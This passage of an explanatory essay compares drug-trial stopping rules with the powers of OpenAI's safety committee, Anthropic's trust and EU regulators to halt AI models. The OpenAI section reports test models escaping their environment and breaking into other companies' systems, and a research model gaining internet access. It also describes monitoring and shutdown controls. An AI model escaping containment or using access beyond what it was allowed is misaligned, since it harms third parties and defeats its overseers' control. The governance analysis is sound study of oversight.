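or below its negative. For five looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, c is about 2.04. At the first look the boundary is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56.

Suppose a trial plans to enrol 1,000 patients in each group and checks deaths after every 200. Throughout the trial, 10% of patients on the drug die, compared with 6% on placebo. These numbers are invented, but the p-values come from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

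| Look | Patients per group | Deaths on drug | Deaths on placebo | z | Boundary | Boundary as a p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 12 | 1.47 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 400 | 40 | 24 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 600 | 60 | 36 | 2.55 | 2.63 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 800 | 80 | 48 | 2.95 | 2.28 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 1,000 | – | – | – | 2.04 | 0.0417 |

At the second look, 64 of 800 patients have died, or 8%. The standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 × 2/400), or 0.01918, and the difference of 0.04 divided by the standard error is 2.09. A committee that used a threshold of 1.96 at every look would stop there. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the committee continues at the second look, narrowly continues at the third, and stops at the fourth.

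With these death rates, the committee stops once the drug group has about 25 more deaths than the placebo group, no matter which look it has reached. That gap is much stronger evidence among 400 patients than among 2,000, which is why the boundary for z starts so high.

If the committee waits from the second look to the fourth, the drug group's excess deaths rise from 16 to 32. But if the drug is really harmless, stopping at the second look could deprive future patients of a useful treatment. Many trials therefore require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and committees treat the boundaries as guidance to weigh against other evidence. Bank capital thresholds are also fixed in advance, but they make no allowance for chance.

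Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the estimated effect, because a trial is most likely to cross the boundary when chance has pushed its results toward it. In a simulation from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate among trials that found a significant effect was 0.53. A committee can be right to stop a trial even if the estimated effect is too large.

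### The trial that overturned a treatment

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, expecting to prevent deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the work of the philosopher Bennett Holman, who sees the episode as a case of massive bias from drug companies' funding.

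The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government body, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test the theory. The trial began in 1987. Investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed patients' extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients to a drug or a placebo. In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide.

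Debra Echt and colleagues reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) that 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). A simple comparison of these totals gives a z of about 4.0, which is beyond every boundary in the table above except the first. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, researchers continued to test a third drug, moricizine, but stopped in 1992 because it also increased deaths.

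The drugs suppressed the extra beats, so a doctor treating one patient would have seen the heartbeat improve and, if the patient then died, would have blamed the heart disease. The harm could be seen only by comparing patients who took the drugs with those who took a placebo.

Guidelines may since have restricted flecainide too widely in response to the result. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that they extended the ban to patients with other heart conditions without relevant data, and that later trials excluded those patients. This made it harder to collect the evidence that could have narrowed the ban. A clinical hold is easier to undo because the FDA has to tell the company what would resolve it.

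### What AI development lacks

Deaths are easy to count, and everyone agrees that they matter. AI developers have no comparable measure that covers everything from bad medical advice to help with building a weapon. Before a release they rely mostly on test scores, which are indirect evidence, much as extra heartbeats were. A model could improve on a safety test and still do more harm in use. Without an agreed outcome to measure, no one can set a stopping boundary.

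Comparison groups are possible for some AI harms. Software companies already run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, and they face the same problem with repeated checks. In simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, four uncorrected checks raised the false alarm rate to 11%, while O'Brien-Fleming boundaries kept it close to 5%. With one interim check, the correction raised the maximum sample from 500 to at most 519. A developer could use this method to test whether a new model gives dangerous medical advice to more users than the old one does. It would not work for a cyberattack that harms people in both groups, or for a catastrophe so rare and severe that nobody can wait for several to occur.

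The burden of proof also differs. A drug company needs the FDA's permission, or at least its silence, before it treats the first patient. AI developers can generally release a model unless someone with authority objects, so an overseer who is merely unsure has weak grounds to stop them. Reversing that rule would make a veto much easier to use, but it would also bring the drug system's delays and its incentive to submit too much paperwork. A late stop is also less useful for some AI models, because the FDA can keep a drug from new patients, but a developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after publishing them.

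An AI company could copy some of the procedure without solving these problems. Before testing, it could write down which results would delay a release and which would end the delay. It could also give the results to an outside panel before its executives see them, so that nobody with a stake in the launch can adjust the threshold afterwards.

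## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to halt releases

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing an AI model, much as the FDA can stop a drug trial. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It cannot dismiss anyone, so its power is much milder than the one the board used to fire Sam Altman as CEO in 2023.

In September 2024, the committee gained the power to delay launches, as Peters reported in The Verge. Altman left the committee that year. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Nicole Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat after Altman's 2023 dismissal.

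### What California and Delaware obtained

OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control over the business, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a new structure, in which the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit kept a special class of shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI promised in return, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar commitments.

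The special shares give the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Both the nonprofit's board and the shareholders can remove directors, but the shareholders cannot choose the replacements. According to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the deal, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months. The nonprofit owned 26% of the company at the time. If those shares carry ordinary votes and the nonprofit voted them all against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it for it to pass.

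The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or weaken the special shares. This is better protection than Ben & Jerry's directors had when their new owner rewrote the bylaws. But it lasts only while the nonprofit keeps the shares, and its board may decide to give them up.

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, so the usual duty to balance it against stockholders' interests does not apply. A director who votes to delay a lucrative model therefore has a very strong legal defence. A director who votes for a release for the money would be harder to catch, since she can nearly always argue that the release also serves humanity.

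The committee oversees the safety and security of OpenAI's model development and deployment. It can require steps to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

An approval right is stronger than a power to halt. A release that needs approval waits until the committee decides, and a committee that lacks information can withhold its consent. With only a power to halt, the committee must act in time or the release goes ahead. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what happens when the committee does nothing.

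As chair, Kolter may sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety. He therefore has the same safety information as the directors, but that may not be enough, since Helen Toner was a director in 2022 when she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

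### What the attorneys general can do

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of the company's mission, a material weakening of its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also notify him before any material change to the committee's authority, though the agreement sets no minimum notice period. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and senior company managers every quarter. He can hire experts to review a major transaction at the nonprofit's expense.

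He cannot halt a release himself. If he thinks OpenAI is breaking the agreement, he has to go to a court in San Francisco. His right to notice is still more useful than the one Congress has before a President removes an inspector general, because the 21 days give him time to sue before a major change takes effect, and he doesn't have to persuade a legislature to act.

### The committee's record

A few days after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until the company had taken certain precautions. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

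He gave more detail when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had also delayed the model by asking questions or wanting more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

This is good evidence that the committee can use its veto, at least to delay releases. A false account would have been risky, because many people at OpenAI know when its models were due to come out. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed as a result. His words could describe either a week's wait for a test to finish or three months of redesign.

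The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or it may only have asked for delays they could easily accept. In the earlier model, a short delay has a low C and a low R, so managers' acceptance of one is little evidence of whether the committee could hold back a flagship model for half a year while a competitor released one. A central bank's independence becomes visible only when its governor defies the government, and nobody outside OpenAI knows of a comparable case at the company.

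The informal delays may be more revealing than the formal ones, because a question can hold up a release only if OpenAI waits for the answer. OpenAI therefore seems in practice to treat the committee's review as a condition of release. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, likewise describes the committee as having the final say on new models.

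When Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract, the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or its agreement to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources. Nothing was public about the meetings with the attorneys general either.

### Who stopped what in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Several pauses followed, and the evidence mostly suggests that management, rather than the committee, was responsible for them.

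OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's rules for the most serious risks. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI will not release it without sufficient safeguards. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

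OpenAI applied the framework to a model called Astra. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model and would slow its development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also voluntarily told the White House.

OpenAI announced wider pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing both the July incident and Astra. It had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. TechSpot adds that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, and that the company had also paused research in which models could run code or use the internet. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026)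 also attributes the decision to the company.

The large training run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra the company's first Critical model, able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model within days. Later that month, OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access, and held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

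| When | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Who decided | The committee's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | Two model releases | The committee asked for the delays | Made formal requests |
| August | Part of Astra's development | The company, under its own framework | Not known |
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | The company | Not known |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The company | Not known |
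| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, without a public division of responsibility | Not known |

The committee's halt power applies most directly to the decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, because that decision concerned a release. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision only to OpenAI, so managers, the committee or both could have made it. The delay came during a wider push within the industry to slow the development of increasingly autonomous systems, so managers may have had their own reasons for it.

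None of this shows that the committee failed. If managers stop a project themselves, nobody needs to overrule them. They may have stopped because they expected the committee to insist, which is how a credible veto often works. But the same events could have happened at a company with no such committee, so they aren't evidence that the committee works.

The July incident also showed that a power over releases does not cover models a company never plans to release. The model chiefly responsible was a research model of this kind, so the committee could have refused to approve every OpenAI product that year without affecting it. The committee's remit does include model development, and its right to approve "actions relating to safety and security" could well cover a dangerous experiment, but that depends on the unpublished contract.

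### OpenAI's new halt procedures

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now controls a model from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model begins in isolated research systems. It may then move to internal use, where it can reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code. Finally, it may be released to the public. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

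The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether anyone outside the project has to review the decisions. The review before internal use is an important addition because a model with access to the company's own systems can do damage before any customer sees it.

OpenAI has also changed how it stops a model that is already running. A system called Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page dates to 9 November, can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It operates at the level of the shared computing infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher didn't build a stop function into her program. If Control Room breaks down, the models' output stops too.

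The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and people may take much longer to decide to give it. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring software detected the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that. Earlier that month, The Next Web (2026) had described a rule under which responders pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the rule covered this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. The system now stops the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay for that one kind of event.

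A committee of outside directors cannot make decisions in minutes, so the first order to stop has to come from staff or software. But the committee could have time to decide whether to restart. The autumn pause lasted 11 days, long enough to convene a few directors, show them what went wrong and ask for their approval. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such documentation would give the committee something specific to approve or refuse.

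### Part-time members and overlapping boards

The Not For Private Gain coalition accepts that the committee has used its power, but doubts that it can oversee a company of OpenAI's size and speed. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them check the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

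OpenAI can answer that it already has the expertise, but its safety staff work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews. Congress let inspectors general hire their own staff to avoid this problem. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, Lopatto and Field report, and the committee would struggle to assemble a comparable group. But even three or four analysts of its own could read the raw test results and tell it which questions the company's presentation had left out.

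Under the 2025 agreement, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee has no staff, the most likely reason is that the nonprofit's directors have not insisted on having them.

The nonprofit's directors may not insist, because most of them also sit on the company's board. When the coalition wrote, nine of the ten sat on both boards, with Kolter the only exception. To use the nonprofit's removal power, they would have to dismiss themselves or their colleagues, so it is probably the least usable power in the structure. One advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know more about it. The directors must also train every year on how to keep their duties separate, but this is a modest remedy for such a large conflict.

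Financial interests further complicate the committee's oversight. The coalition counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for example, was one of the committee's four members and runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. The nonprofit will receive additional shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer faster releases.

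The critics also object that OpenAI has never publicly defined "safety and security". They ask, for instance, whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Kolter takes a broad view, telling O'Brien that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from biological weapons to chatbots' effect on people's mental health. His answer is reassuring about how he intends to do the job, but managers who wanted to keep a decision from the committee would rely on the written terms that govern it rather than on an interview.

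Another complaint is about the rules the committee has to apply. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which the coalition calls a "watered-down" version of the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said at the time of publication that the new framework only explains how the company complies with new laws, and that the older one remains the foundation of its approach. Both can be right, because OpenAI has kept its stricter promises but California can fine it only for breaking the narrower ones. Enforcing the rest falls largely to the committee.

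The Preparedness Framework was out of date. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring, and it did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had also intended to add specific safeguards before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before they were in place, and the company had to work them out as it went. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework needed an update.

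### Promises due by October 2026

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to name at least one director besides Kolter who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appears to have done so several weeks before the deadline. On 9 September, Paul Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He helped develop a standard method of training language models at OpenAI and left in 2021. His statement mentions only the nonprofit, so he probably has no seat on the company's board.

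His views suggest he would be willing to use the veto. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimates that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and he lists slower development among the precautions companies can take. He was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took the problem.

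OpenAI also promised to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The first report was due by about the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September, and it is unclear whether the company met the deadline. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain when the committee had used its power and how it learned of incidents.

### How the committee finds out

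The committee can veto a release over a problem only if it knows about the problem. On 27 June, several weeks before OpenAI disclosed the July incident, staff noticed suspicious activity in the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about this or about earlier failures. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by the time Christiano joined, according to Сизов, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his views. Confidentiality may help the committee speak frankly with managers, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee is well informed.

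In October, a week after OpenAI fired them, safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni raised a related worry in a letter to the committee, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's rules as they stood at the time. One of them had opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, accidentally, according to the letter, and reported it within minutes.

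The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals. Their effect on the remaining staff depends less on who was right than on whether the staff understand why the three were dismissed. If they don't, it is safer for them to say less, which leaves the committee less informed.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, a research group that had investigated the July incident. It has not done so, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR as one of four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules for talking to employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. The committee could get evidence that managers have not filtered if the assessors can report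 to it directly.

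## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can override it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can dismiss most of the company's directors but cannot itself halt a release, the reverse of the OpenAI committee's position. Its trustees own no part of the company. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the voting rules it adopted for the sale changed who can overrule the trust.

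### Why Anthropic set up the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Customers and suppliers can partly protect themselves by bargaining over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and nothing to bargain with. Anthropic thought the public's lack of protection mattered more for AI than for most products, because AI could threaten national security or disrupt the economy, and the law did not yet adequately address these risks.

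Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but nobody except its stockholders could hold the directors to its public purpose. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", a trust with a special class of stock, Class T, and the right to elect and remove some of the directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Most trusts hold property for the benefit of particular people, but this one's trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

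The trust has five seats. Trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits, as Anthropic explained when the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined, but they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who were to elect their own successors for one-year terms, so management cannot decline to renew a troublesome trustee, although her fellow trustees can.

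Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other current trustees as Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whose appointment Anthropic had also announced, was no longer a trustee.

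Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". That seems fair, given the current members. They have plenty of experience running institutions and advising governments, but none is known mainly for AI safety research, as Christiano was. They would probably need expert help to judge a disputed test result.

### How the trust got its majority, and lost it

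The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was due to rise to two in July 2024 and three that November, but the trust was slow to use these rights. Its appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined a board that had grown to seven.

The majority lasted about five weeks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty on 7 October.

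| Seats | Who elected them before the share sale | Who elects them now | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Two | Holders of common stock | Stockholders generally | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| One | Investors with voting preferred stock | Stockholders generally | Yasmin Razavi |

The vacancy mattered because the charter in force that October gave the chief executive the casting vote in a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. Nothing suggests that the board split this way, but Anthropic was designing its new share classes during those months. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

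### The new share classes

Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the share sale that closed on 20 November (Anthropic (2026)), paying about $94 billion for roughly 7% of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
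| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, together at most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

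Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. It justified the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Information's sources gave a more practical reason, to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. The two reasons are compatible, since a founder who wants to spend heavily on safety has to resist shareholders who would rather have the money.

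The founders vote the Class F share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A shares, so the public shareholders would decide. New stock cannot dilute the 50.1%, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares.

The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board then splits into three sets of directors with staggered three-year terms. In Delaware, directors with staggered terms can normally be removed only for cause. Unless Anthropic's charter allows removal without cause, the trust could then find it harder to dismiss its directors just as it became the most powerful body in the company.

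### Who can change or end the trust

In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to come by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats.

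The announcement gave no figures. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page on Longterm Wiki, puts the threshold before November 2025 at 75% of certain voting shares. Longterm Wiki is a partly automated database, so it is not a strong authority. A second route involved majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. The reported threshold for the later period is 85%.

Outsiders could not easily check any of this. loops found no override in the company's charter, which required the trust's consent to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares. He concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have required the trust to appoint particular kinds of directors.

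After the October filing, Mowshowitz reported that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits Business Standard's earlier report, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that employees would get special stock to break ties on some issues. The size of the employee majority matters a great deal, but neither Mowshowitz's summary nor the opening pages of the filing specify it.

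Suppose the trust's directors hold back Anthropic's best model for six months, and the founders want to strip the trust of its powers. Whether they can do so depends largely on the rule.

If the reported 85% rule applied to the new general votes, the Class F share would supply 50.1 percentage points. The other 34.9 would have to come from Class A's 49.9, so about 70% of Class A votes would have to support the override. The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion together, which is at least a tenth of the class. They would therefore need up to two-thirds of the remaining votes. Shareholders who didn't vote would count against them, because the threshold is a percentage of all voting power. Winning enough votes would be difficult, but perhaps possible if the delay had caused the share price to collapse.

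Suppose instead that an override needs only the Class F share and two-thirds of the employees' Class E votes, a threshold assumed for this example. Four of the seven founders could commit the Class F share. If 6,000 employees had one vote each, 4,000 would have to agree, and the public shareholders would have no say. During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, 91% of its employees signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return. That level of agreement would meet a two-thirds requirement, and even an 85% one.

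Under either rule, outside investors could not override the trust without the founders, because they would have at most 49.9% of the votes under the first rule and none under the second.

### From a trustee's worry to a halted release

A trustee can't respond to the planned release of a dangerous model unless she knows about it. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain major actions, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary product launch may not qualify, so she could depend on what managers and directors tell her.

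She can then raise the matter directly with Anthropic's leaders, because advising them and the board is part of a trustee's job. This informal route may well be the trust's most effective. The trustees choose most of the chief executive's board, so he has good reason to take their advice seriously, and a short delay does him little harm.

If he refuses, the trustees cannot overrule him. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing expressly denies that the trust has authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees have to persuade the directors, who owe their duties to the company and its stockholders and must decide for themselves. If all four trust-appointed directors agree, they can outvote the other three and instruct management to wait.

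The board's safety and risk committee is probably the best place to start. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official under President Trump, and the trust had appointed both. But it is unclear whether management has to bring a release to the directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the board. If management can release a model without asking the board, the directors have to notice the problem themselves and intervene in time.

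If directors will not intervene, the trust could use its Class T share to replace them with people who take the danger more seriously. Voting them out might be quick, but finding willing, qualified candidates who are free of conflicts takes much longer. The trust left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months when there was no urgency. To use this power in an emergency, trustees would need a list of replacements ready.

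The new directors would then have to make management obey. Their last resort would be to dismiss the chief executive, and they would face the same problems OpenAI's board had in 2023. Unlike Eldon Klaassen at Allegro, though, Anthropic's founders could not use their shares to remove the trust's directors. The founders would have to act against the trust itself, and they would need the employees' help.

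Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article from The Wall Street Journal, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees can do this only by choosing directors who will stop them. That may be enough for a decision that will take a year, such as whether to build a new kind of system, but it is a poor way to stop a model due for release within days.

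Most of the trust's known actions are appointments. The trustees' private advice may have changed some decisions, just as the OpenAI committee's questions delayed some releases, but the trustees have never publicly forced Anthropic to do something its managers opposed.

### The argument over the override

Critics asked early on whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. If a supermajority of stockholders could abolish it, the trustees could act only until enough of them objected. Some critics worried about Amazon and Google, which had invested heavily, and about an activist who might buy up shares, remove the trustees and profit when the share price rose.

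The new structure largely addresses the concern about outside investors. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares carry almost no votes, and an activist who bought every Class A share on the market still couldn't outvote the founders. But this protection depends on the founders' votes, so it doesn't help the trust in a dispute with them.

Anthropic justified the override by calling the trust an experiment and saying that companies rarely get something like this right on the first try. It did not yet recommend the trust to others. Without an override, nobody could correct a group of trustees who choose their own successors if it went badly wrong. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and an override limits how much the company can lose if they prove unfit.

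Fried and Reiter argue that a shareholder override can also help the guardians' structure survive. Trustees who know they can lose their powers will avoid positions that almost everyone else considers unreasonable. Investors then have less reason to fear the structure, fight it or demand its repeal. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

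This is a good argument about ordinary disputes. A trustee who wanted Anthropic to boycott a country, for example, should probably have to worry about how much support she would lose. The argument is much weaker for the extreme events, with consequences far beyond the company, that Anthropic gave as its reason for having a trust. A trustee who wants to hold back a very profitable model because of a 5% chance of disaster may be both right and very unpopular, and pressure to be moderate could lead her to say nothing. The disaster will probably not happen, so even a correct decision will usually look like a mistake afterwards.

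The November sale also casts some doubt on the claim that investors need an override. Investors paid about $94 billion for shares that gave them no realistic way to remove the trustees. Anthropic was unusually desirable in a booming market, and a less desirable company might have had to offer more. Investors may also have trusted the founders to protect the share price. At $83 a share, each founder's Class A stock was worth about $20 billion, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

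That wealth is one reason to worry about the founders' part in an override. Anthropic chose trustees without a financial stake so that money would not affect their judgement, then gave a decisive vote on the trustees' future to seven people with a very large stake. Two of the seven are the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. If managers can help remove an overseer, she has to keep them content, which limits her independence much more than having to keep a broad group of dispersed shareholders reasonably content.

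The founders can reasonably answer that they created the trust voluntarily and gave it a majority of the board, and that their votes protect it from shareholders who might care only about profit. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the founders also cannot override the trust alone. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might refuse to help weaken the trust, especially if the founders seemed to be acting for money.

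It is uncertain how much protection the employees would provide. They depend on the founders for their jobs and promotions, and those who own ordinary shares would lose money from a long delay, as OpenAI's employees might have. Some would know the evidence for delaying the model better than the trustees. That would make their votes useful if the ballot were secret and they had time to think, but less so during a crisis, with the chief executive asking for their support.

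Anthropic could reduce this conflict and still keep an override by excluding executives from the vote, or by requiring a waiting period during which the trust's directors stayed in office and the disputed model stayed unreleased. Neither change would let bad trustees stay for ever. A waiting period would also give the trustees time to explain themselves to the employees, which OpenAI's directors never really did.

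## Governments' powers to stop or withdraw an AI model

Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to vote to overrule the company's trust, but they cannot overrule a government. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to enforce an order to take an AI model off the market. The United States has no law written for this purpose, although members of Congress have made three serious proposals.

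### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. It places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

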